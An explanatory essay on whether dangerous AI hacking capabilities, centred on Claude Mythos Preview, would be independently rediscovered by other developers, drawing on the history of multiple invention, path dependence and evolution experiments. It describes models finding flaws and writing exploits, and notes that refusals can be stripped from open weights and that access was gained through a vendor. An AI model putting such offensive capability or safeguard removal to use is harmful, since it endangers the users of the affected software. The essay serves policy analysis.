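# Whether dangerous AI capabilities would be independently rediscovered across developers

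## What does it mean for another developer to rediscover a capability?

Independent rediscovery happens when a second developer reaches a capability without using the first developer's model, outputs, methods or staff. A capability is dangerous if it could cause large-scale harm when a person misuses the model or the model acts on its own. A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and they build them in much the same way. When one of them finds that its model has a dangerous capability, it can hold the model back. How much that achieves depends on how soon other developers will have the same capability, and on whether they would have had it anyway.

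The question became pressing on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that, because of the model's skill at hacking, it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restriction, reported that a few weeks of work with the model had turned up thousands of flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write exploits, which are programs or procedures that use a flaw to gain unauthorised control. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could make repairs before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026),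 which describes how the company tested the model, explained that its formal safety policy did not require the restriction. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which later widened the programme, still made general release conditional on safeguards that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer had yet built.

A head start for defenders is useful only if others will later gain the same capabilities. Anthropic expected that they would, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

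Few people disputed that other developers would follow, but they disagreed about when, and about how much there was to match. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said defenders had about six months before freely downloadable models caught up at finding bugs. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in late May, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that they expected models of this level to be widely available in six to twelve months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, estimates that foreign adversaries will reach this level by November 2026 or sooner. That is roughly the announcement date plus the estimated seven-month gap between Chinese and American models. *5 Takes on Mythos* estimates that downloadable models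 will catch up in one to two years.

The sceptics thought other developers had less catching up to do. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that both sides kept conflating, writing exploits and finding flaws. Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of trend, but its practical advantage at finding flaws was uncertain because earlier models were already good at that. Stamos and Cheng's team were therefore forecasting somewhat different things. By October 2026, a US government body estimated that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Beijing company Z.ai, was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out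 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On that estimate, the shorter forecasts have held up better.

### Where a general model gets its abilities

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, has about 753 billion of them, according to noze's technical write-up *GLM-5.3*. The weights start out arbitrary, and the model's output is nonsense. The developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and after each round of predictions shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right fragments more likely. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Collections like this usually contain a lot of computer code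 and a lot of discussion of what is wrong with it. A model that predicts such material well has learned something about software flaws, even if nobody intended it to.

The developer then post-trains the model by giving it good answers to imitate or tasks to attempt, and reinforcing what works. Post-training shapes the model's skills and behavior, and can change both substantially. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs in its post-training.

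At this point the model can still only produce text. To act, it needs tools. A surrounding program treats some of the text as commands, runs them on a computer and returns the results to the model, which uses them to choose its next step. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version of this. They put the model on an isolated system with a piece of software and its source code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the software to test for possible flaws, and then either reported a flaw or stated that it had found none.

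Carlini and his co-authors also write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is probably the most important claim in the dispute, because every other leading developer is pursuing those same improvements. But outsiders can't verify it, because Anthropic keeps its training mix private, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out a lot of coding practice that resembles security work.

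Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all, while anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Mythos Preview is closed, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone who downloads it has its capabilities immediately, without rediscovering them. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up these controls, and people who have the weights can often remove a model's trained refusals with little effort.

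### Six routes to the same capability

When a second developer announces a model with the same skill as the first developer's model, it could have acquired that skill in any of six ways, or through a mixture of them. The result may look the same from outside in each case.

The best candidate for independent rediscovery in this case is GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. AISI says that some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen came in April 2026, from GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Training a large model takes months, so OpenAI must have made most of its choices before Anthropic announced anything. GPT-5.5 is still only a candidate, because the two companies read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, and no outsider can rule out that something useful passed between them.

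A rediscovery could be prompted by an existence proof, meaning the knowledge that something can be done. This knowledge can speed up a rival even when no method leaks, because the people who control the budget can be confident that the money will not be wasted. In June 2026 the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 claimed to have built "a Chinese version of Mythos", according to Titcomb's *China claims to have developed AI 'cyber nuclear weapon'* (2026). He conceded that the system was less powerful by itself and needed the company's other technology to match the original. The claim proves little about what Qihoo can do and does not establish that Mythos prompted the work, but it does show that the company was measuring itself against a model it could not use. Z.ai's founder has also publicly set a target of an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year, according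 to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Published methods are a more ordinary route to the same capability. Researchers routinely release their tools. Anthropic, for example, published the test program and dataset for SCONE-bench along with its measurements of Mythos Preview. SCONE-bench scores models on simulated attacks against smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Another developer can use these materials as a starting point for measuring or improving this skill in its own models.

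People also carry knowledge between developers when they change jobs. Platformer cited a report that Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI laboratory, had hired an xAI cofounder away from OpenAI, so that person would have worked at three competing laboratories. Even without taking any documents, someone like that can remember which experiments failed and save a new employer from repeating them.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks and uses its responses as training text. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of the Mythos decision, gives distillation as part of the explanation for how Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so a developer that restricts its model also makes it harder to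 distil.

The last route is theft of the weights. Anyone who copies the weights file has the whole model without training anything. Platformer's columnist thought the announcement had sharply raised the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights. In the closest publicly reported event in Just Security's account, a group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. That is less serious than theft, because a model's owner can cut off such access, whereas a thief with the weights could keep using the model indefinitely.

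Diffusion is the general word for the spread of a capability by any of these routes. Work that follows an existence proof is better counted separately. It technically meets the definition of independent, because it uses none of the first developer's weights, outputs, methods or staff, but without the first developer's example the second might have tried years later or never. Mixed cases are also hard to classify. For example, a company could distil a rival's model for general coding and then work out the security part itself.

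### Three questions, and two measures of time

People arguing about Mythos often conflate three questions: whether other developers would develop the same capability at all, how long they would take, and whether they would do it without the first developer's help.

Just Security concludes that restricting release "only buys time", which is a claim about whether other developers will get the capability, by whatever route. Its evidence mixes independent development with copying. It says OpenAI and Google were likely to develop similar capabilities themselves, but it also cites how fast Chinese developers have caught up, which is partly due to distillation. If copying accounts for most of that record, others will still get the capability, but they will do so by using the first developer's model, and a developer that never exposed its model might buy a good deal of time. The IAPS date has the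 same weakness. The past seven-month gap includes whatever copying took place, and it need not hold for a model that hardly anybody can query.

Capability lag is the time between one model reaching a measured level and another model, or class of models, reaching it. For example, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, which makes a lag of four months. The lag depends on the test. AISI also found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on short, separate tasks, but a lag of nearly seven months on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The lag also depends on which dates are compared. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview in general internal use from 24 February, six weeks before the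 company announced it, and a lag measured from the announcement leaves out those weeks.

Counterfactual delay is how much later a capability would have appeared if a given developer had not built it. Nobody can observe this directly, unlike capability lag, which anyone can calculate from the test scores and dates of two existing models. Without a leader to copy or compete with, the follower might have taken longer, or a third developer might have built the capability before the follower did.

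The lag and the delay can differ widely. The leading open-weight developers needed months to catch up with Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 appeared within weeks. The lag is useful for estimating how long defenders have before criminals can download such a model, while the delay is useful for deciding whether to build the model.

### Convergence and contingency

Convergence is the tendency of separate lines of development to reach the same result. According to the convergence view of hacking, a model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw also understands it well enough to exploit one. The leading developers are all pursuing better coding, better reasoning and longer unsupervised work, with similar data and methods. On this view, each of them will therefore build a model that can exploit flaws, whether it means to or not, and chance differences in their schedules will decide who does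 so first.

A result is contingent if it depends on particular events or choices that could have gone otherwise. Those who think dangerous capabilities are contingent can reply that developers decide how much security material goes into the training data, how much the model practices exploits, and how much money to spend. Followers make those decisions partly by watching the leader, and they learn partly from its outputs. Without the leader, the capability might come much later, in a weaker form, or first to a company with other priorities.

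The case for convergence is stronger if developers with little contact reach the same level of capability at about the same time, especially if the second had fixed its plans before the first made its results public. It is also stronger if the capability appears in models whose developers were not aiming for it, or if hacking scores rise with general coding scores across companies. GPT-5.5's results count as evidence for convergence because AISI took them as a sign that the recent gains extended beyond a single family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

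The case for contingency is stronger if models of equal general ability differ widely at hacking, if the skill appears only after a developer trains for it, or if a developer can leave it out without much weakening the model's other abilities. It would also be stronger if trailing developers stalled whenever they lost access to the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview stood about seven months above trend is some evidence for contingency, since it suggests that Anthropic had done something its rivals had not. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from three to thirteen months. *How good is Mythos?* also places the model almost exactly on trend on one test, CyberGym, although Epoch AI suspects that the best models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

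A short capability lag is not, by itself, evidence for either independent rediscovery or copying. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. The lag may have shrunk because open-weight developers got better at building models or because they got better at copying them.

Even for a single model, it can be hard to tell whether a capability emerged without being targeted or was trained deliberately. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* relays Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3's hacking skills as emergent, having developed during post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) presents the same release as a case of Chinese laboratories deliberately tuning their models for such work. Both accounts could be true if Z.ai trained the model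 on some security tasks and it then became good at others. An outsider would need to see what went into the post-training to settle the question.

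## How often are inventions made more than once?

The history of science and technology offers a far larger sample than the few AI models tested for hacking. A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently, and a singleton is one that only a single person or group makes. The telephone is the usual example of a multiple. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent on 14 February 1876, hours before Elisha Gray, who had been working on a telephone separately, got to the patent office. If most important inventions are multiples, then when one developer declines to build something, another will usually build it.

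In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, taken largely from histories of science. It includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telescope, for which it names nine claimants. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases by 1961, according to the economist Carolyn Stein. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

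Merton concluded from these examples, in John Hedley Brooke's summary, that multiples are the rule and singletons are the cases that need explaining. On this view, most singletons look single only because one person published first and the others dropped the work or never finished it. Merton also cited as evidence that scientists worry about priority and hurry into print, which would make little sense if nobody else were close to the same discovery.

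Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries are inevitable "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians seldom know how many people tried and failed to make a discovery, so they can't say how many searchers it takes to make one likely. Merton argued that if funders cut the number of searchers far enough, a discovery could stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

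In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the law professor Mark Lemley extended the argument to patents, claiming that two or more teams independently arrive at almost all significant new technologies at about the same time. His reasons apply well beyond patents. Inventors respond to the same demand, and when a component suddenly becomes cheap, many people see what it makes possible. Each step in a long process tends to lead to the next, whoever takes it, and physics limits how many designs can work. Lemley thinks the exceptions often come from accidents.

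Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. But people mostly sue over patents worth money, so this is weak evidence about ordinary inventions. In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), Howells and Katznelson argue that Lemley gets the facts wrong in his historical cases, including Edison, the Wright brothers and Watt. *Lemley Responds* (2011) defends a picture of multiple inventors "both building on and racing against each other". That may be enough for patent theory, but it considerably weakens the case for independent rediscovery, since an inventor who builds on a rival's work isn't independent of it.

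### Multiples by chance

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance could produce much the same list of discoveries made independently by more than one person, so a long list may not show that discoveries come when their time is ripe. Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples. Some men get an apple to themselves, some reach for an apple that another man is already holding, and some apples stay on the tree.

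If there are many searchers, each with a small and independent chance of finding a given idea, the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution. Its one parameter, μ, is the average number of finders per idea, counting the ideas that nobody finds. The probability that an idea has exactly k finders is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The lists contain no singletons and no missed ideas, so nobody can work out μ from them by simple averaging. The ratio of triplets to doublets gets round this. Dividing P(3) by P(2) leaves μ/3, and Merton's ratio is 51/179, or 0.285, which makes μ about 0.85. The arithmetic is easier to follow with μ = 1, which is Price's apple tree:

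| Finders per idea | Ideas, out of 1,000 | Finders involved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 |
| 3 | 61 | 184 |
| 4 or more | 19 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

About 37 per cent of the ideas are never found. Of the 632 that are, 264 (42 per cent) have more than one finder. The match with Merton's 264 cases is a coincidence. The share is higher among finders, since only 368 of the 1,000 are alone and the other 632 (63 per cent) find something that someone else also finds.

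The 42 per cent is the share of discovered ideas that were found more than once, and the 63 per cent is the share of finders whose idea someone else also found. The second figure is higher because each multiple has at least two finders. It is also the relevant one for the counterfactual question, which is about a particular finder: if this team had not done the work, would anyone else have? Removing one searcher from a large group does not affect the others, so the number of other finders still follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The chance of at least one other finder is therefore 1 − e^(−μ), which is 63 per cent when μ is 1 and 57 per cent with Merton's 0.85.

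A team that knows it came first is less likely to have a rival find the same idea, because the rival has only the rest of the period to do so. Each of the 632 ideas has one first finder, and somebody follows in 264 cases, so a first finder's average chance of being followed is again 42 per cent. The chance is still close to 63 per cent if the team was very early, but much lower if it was late.

In *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports that the Poisson model accounts for almost all the variation in the number of independent discoverers per multiple on both lists. In a further analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the data better than either genius or the spirit of the age. Two critics, Brannigan and Wanner, had proposed that communication matters more, because other teams stop once one announces its result. Simonton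 found that any such effect was small and slightly in the opposite direction.

The 37 per cent is an extrapolation, though, because a good fit to the multiples does not confirm the rest of the table. Simonton simulated several versions of the model, and they produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of ideas that nobody finds.

Using a single value of μ for all discoveries is also doubtful. Merton's figures include 34 cases with four or more discoverers, whereas a Poisson distribution with μ = 0.85 would give about 13. Compilers may be more likely to notice discoveries that many people made. It seems at least as likely that some problems attract many researchers while most attract very few, in which case the average μ is a poor guide to any particular problem.

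### What counts as the same invention

Ogburn and Thomas searched for multiples and did not count inventions overall, so their list can show that multiples happen but not how often. The list also uses a loose standard for what counts as the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many of the paired inventions were only similar. Ogburn and Thomas were aware of this problem. They paired Kant's account of how the solar system formed with Laplace's, while admitting that Laplace's was more detailed. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, says critics "pilloried" the list for this kind of imprecision.

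The list includes discoveries made decades apart. Kant proposed the nebular hypothesis in 1755 and Laplace in 1796, and Mendel's 1865 work on heredity was rediscovered in 1900. These count as multiples just as the telephone does, where the gap was a few hours. For someone deciding whether to hold back a dangerous technology, though, a rival who arrives 35 years later is almost the same as no rival.

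Independence is the hardest thing to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started by working backwards from a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication describing a Russian inventor's electric tram, but nobody knows whether it influenced his own. Even inventors who never heard of each other may all depend on one earlier result without which none of them would have succeeded.

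However, Simonton thinks the lists may greatly undercount multiples, especially discoveries made independently by only a few people. The lists can miss secret work, such as that of British government cryptographers whose discoveries stayed classified while academics made them again.

### Counts with a denominator

A better design starts with a whole population of projects and looks for duplicates. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, did this for structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require a team to deposit its result in a shared databank before publication, and the databank keeps it confidential, usually for two to six months. If a second team deposits the same or a closely related structure before the first team's becomes public, the second team can't have copied it from the databank. In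 2013, for example, a team at the University of California, Irvine, and one at Leiden deposited nearly identical structures of the same protein complex a week apart.

Between 1999 and 2017 Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent. Only 5.6 per cent of the races had three or more competitors. This is far less duplication than the lists had led people to expect, but the test is narrow because it doesn't count a rival six months from finishing. Rivals that had deposited nothing when the winner published took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams beaten later in the process, and were more likely to use the winner's structure in their own work. Once the first result is out, it is often impossible to learn what the second team would have done alone.

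The same study weakens Merton's argument from scientists' anxiety. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to lose a race to a competitor between submitting a paper and publishing it. Their average estimate was 27 per cent, nine times the rate of 3 per cent in the databank. A developer's claim that its rivals are about to build the same thing should therefore be treated with caution, because such a belief can be sincere and still be wrong.

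Michaël Bikard's *Idea twins* (2020) describes a wider, automated search for simultaneous discoveries. The search looks for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together, in the same brackets, for the same idea. It found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million medical and biological papers. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, warns against dividing one number by the other to get a base rate, because the method can only detect pairs where both papers have enough citations. Bikard's pairs are still useful for comparing what became of two versions of one idea.

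Clancy estimates a 2 to 3 per cent chance that someone else will independently complete a typical piece of academic research while it is under way. The figure for patents is much smaller. The United States used to hold a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Even if every decision from 1998 to 2014 involved independent invention, these cases would amount to only 0.02 per cent of patents. This is consistent with Lemley's evidence from lawsuits if independent inventors concentrate on the few valuable patents.

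Differences in the importance of the inventions seem to explain much of the disagreement between the counts. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 historically important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for other attempts at each. For 105 of them, or 55 per cent, someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious effort. For 72, or 38 per cent, there was more than one success or near-success. The share changed little over time or between kinds of invention. Potter had to make many judgement calls about independence, and historians record rival efforts mainly when the invention mattered. Still, he did not start from a list of known multiples, so his sample avoids the worst fault of the older lists.

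In structural biology, too, scientists can often guess beforehand which proteins will matter, and those proteins attract more teams. The most popular group of related proteins in one dataset had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy shows how much this can affect the chance of rediscovery over the long run. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making a discovery each year, probably nobody else will make it within 20 years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else does falls to 12 per cent. These annual rates are rough, and the calculation assumes they stay constant, which they may not.

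Wars and closed borders offer another test, because they cut researchers off from each other's results for years. During the First World War, papers on opposing sides grew less similar in subject each year. The Cold War kept some Soviet and Western mathematics apart for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague turned out to know a body of work on it. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but its smaller branches are not. That seems right, although the wartime comparison measures how similar the topics were, not how many discoveries both sides made.

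### A few large, secretive developers

Dangerous AI capabilities are probably more like Potter's inventions than the average protein, since the leading developers are all pursuing better coding and reasoning. Judging by past cases of multiple invention, it is therefore more likely than not that another developer would eventually develop the same capabilities.

The Poisson model can't be much more exact than that, because it assumes many independent searchers. Having only a few developers changes the estimate only slightly. With five developers, each with a one-in-five chance, μ is still 1, and the chance that at least one of the other four succeeds is 59 per cent instead of 63. Whether the developers are independent matters far more. If a capability follows from methods that all five already use, one developer's success means the others will almost certainly succeed too, but if it depends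 on a trick that one company found by luck and kept secret, the others' chance could be close to zero. A base rate averages over both situations, so it may be inaccurate for each of them.

The record of past inventions also covers the wrong timescale. A rate of 10 per cent a year is high for science, yet it implies only about a 5 per cent chance that a rival makes the same discovery within any six months. The leading AI developers are much closer together than ordinary scientific competitors, unless the gap of a few weeks between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was a great coincidence. Direct measurements of their models are therefore better evidence on timing than any list of old inventions. Direct evidence is also better for software flaws, because researchers can check how often two people find the same one.

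Like AI companies, structural biologists are secretive because their results are expensive to produce and cheap to imitate. But they make dated, confidential deposits in a databank, which economists can later examine. AI developers have no such databank, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a second company's model was already running when the first company announced its own.

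## Does technology tend to arrive at the same place by different routes?

Nobody can tell from counts of past inventions alone why two teams build the same thing, or whether the same causes apply to AI developers. Convergence theories emphasise outside pressures, while contingency theories emphasise early accidents.

Technological determinism is a loose family of views that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's arguments, because its strongest version, that human choices make no difference, is easy to refute. A more modest version, based on military and economic competition, is harder to dismiss.

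When a new technology gives its adopters an advantage in war or trade, the countries or firms that refuse it, perhaps for good reasons, lose ground until they either adopt it or lose their influence. This can happen even if nobody wants it to. The pressure to adopt depends on how strong the competition is. Japan let its firearms fall far behind Europe's during two centuries of peace and near-isolation, and began to modernise them soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

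Competition can explain why a useful function recurs, but not why one design wins over another that works equally well. Because competition favours whatever helps the adopter, it should push developers strongly towards hacking skill, which armies and intelligence agencies want and which seems to come with the coding skill that companies sell. A dangerous capability that nobody wanted to buy or use would be less likely to recur.

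*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes a bolder claim about a much longer period. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting a capability only delays it, because either someone reaches it by an indirect route or general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

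Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability could be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or it could be within reach and people might never develop it, even as other research continued. The conjecture also leaves much of the path open. Bostrom allows that in a rerun of history, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time or place, or there might have been only a slow trickle of inventions. A long-run outcome can still be easier to predict than the steps towards it, just as it can be easier to know where a traveller will be five hours into a journey than one hour in.

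The conjecture is nearly useless to a developer deciding whether to hold back a model, since it would be true whether the next developer took six weeks or sixty years. Its condition, that technological development in general doesn't stop, is more informative. One company's restraint doesn't come close to stopping development, so on Bostrom's view it can change when a capability arrives and who has it first, but not whether it arrives.

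### How a small lead grows

Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on what happened along the way, including trivial events. The economist W. Brian Arthur gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The drivers have no preference, so at first they choose more or less at random. Once many more of them happen to be using one side, using the other becomes dangerous, and soon everyone drives on the same side. Nobody could have predicted which side from the drivers' preferences.

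Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, turned this idea into a model of technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), goes through the steps. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters come one at a time and keep what they choose. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are

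payoff from A = a + r × n_A

payoff from B = b + r × n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, a is larger than b, and r is how much each earlier adopter adds. This person will give up on A once B's lead, n_B − n_A, is greater than (a − b)/r. The same reasoning, with the letters swapped, applies to people who prefer B.

Suppose people get 2 extra points from the technology they naturally prefer, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. The critical lead is then 20 adopters. Until one technology is more than 20 ahead, everyone follows their own preference, and the lead moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails. If A gets 21 ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so A gains every new adopter from then on. Arthur calls this lock-in. One of the two technologies is certain to take over eventually,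 and each has a 50 per cent chance of doing so.

If B's supporters are half as keen, they switch to A once it is 11 ahead, while A's supporters still don't switch until B is 21 ahead. A now wins with probability 21/(21 + 11), or about 66 per cent, so stronger support makes a technology more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it.

Some technologies get worse or more expensive as they spread. Hydroelectric power does, because the good dam sites run out. In such cases, new adopters turn to whichever competing technology is less widely used, the market settles into a predictable split, and early chance events have no lasting effect.

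Arthur suggests that petrol cars beat steam cars because of lock-in. Both were serious options in the 1890s. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and their production runs extended its lead. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that engineers could design a steam system that weighed about the same as a conventional one, with fuel costs no higher. But the study's estimate was for a hypothetical car, so it is weak evidence that steam would have done as well on the road.

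In Arthur's model, both technologies are open to everyone, with no patents or trade secrets, and adopters don't consider what later adopters will do. Neither assumption fits the leading AI developers, who keep much of their work secret and plan around each other's releases. Arthur also found that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off.

### The typewriter keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes, whose early typewriter tended to jam when the metal arms carrying the letters collided. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams, and the gunmaker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs that avoided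 the jamming were appearing, some with more sensible keyboards. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

According to David, Remington's layout prevailed because of touch typing, which came in during the late 1880s and was taught on that layout from the start. A typewriter was worth more to an office if trained typists could use it, and a typist's training was worth more if many offices had the matching machine, so each sale or lesson made the next one more likely. Retraining typists was also expensive, while changing keyboards was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* describes a similar effect in railways, where a gauge is worth more to a railway the more connecting lines use it.

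David also claimed that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. His evidence included a wartime US Navy experiment with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. Faster typing supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their popular account, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes a Navy study in which 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout sped up by 75 per cent, against 28 per cent for 18 typists given further training on QWERTY. But the Navy report calculated the two gains differently, in a way that reduced the QWERTY figure, and Dvorak himself reportedly ran the experiment. A more careful government test in the 1950s favoured QWERTY. Ten typists retraining on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day took well over 25 days to regain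 their old speed, and then improved more slowly than a matched group on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the popular story that QWERTY won because of one typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888. Contests were common, and in early 1889 The New York Times reported that a typist using the rival Caligraph held the championship, at 126 words a minute.

Liebowitz and Margolis's reply is convincing about the Navy study but less so about beginners, because the 1950s test used people who already knew QWERTY. They were also defending a much wider claim, that markets seldom get stuck with bad products, which one keyboard can't prove or disprove.

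In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) defend QWERTY on different grounds. Some letters on the early Remington machines had to have neighbouring arms, and QWERTY gave these to letters that rarely follow each other in English. Someone typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have struck neighbouring arms in succession 146 times with QWERTY, but 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was neither an accident nor inferior, given the technology of the time.

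But a clever design can still be contingent. Sholes was solving a problem with one mechanism, typewriter arms that jammed. Thomas Edison had already patented a typewriter in 1872 that printed from a wheel and had no arms to jam. If a machine like that had sold first, its maker would have had no reason to put the keys in Sholes's order.

Whether Dvorak's keyboard is faster matters for the economists' debate about markets, but hardly at all for rediscovery, which depends on whether a second inventor starting afresh would have produced the QWERTY layout. Almost certainly nobody would have. The typewriter itself, however, was invented repeatedly, and David introduces Sholes as the fifty-second man to invent it.

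### Replaying evolution

Biologists have debated a similar question about evolution for decades. Nobody can rerun the 1870s to see which keyboard emerges, but biologists can run something like that experiment with bacteria. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and playing it again. He expected a very different set of animals, almost certainly without humans. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions. For example, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes. Conway Morris thinks something like human intelligence was likely to appear eventually.

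In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain and kept them in identical conditions, with a small supply of glucose as food. The flasks also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't live on when oxygen is present. All twelve populations came to grow faster on glucose, but for more than 30,000 generations none could use the citrate. By about generation 31,500, one population had gained that ability.

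The ability to use citrate may have required only a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any of the populations at any time, or earlier mutations may have enabled it in the one population where it appeared. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, tested the two explanations by thawing samples from different points in that population's past and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was enough, old samples should have produced citrate users as often as recent ones. The team found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced some, but rarely. At least one enabling mutation had therefore arisen by about generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before any of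 the bacteria could use citrate.

This is unusually good evidence of contingency, because the populations started out the same, lived in the same environment and could not copy each other. But the ability to use citrate, which was rare as a by-product, is far less contingent when the bacteria badly need it. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew the bacteria with little besides citrate to live on. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some of which took the first steps within as few as 12 generations.

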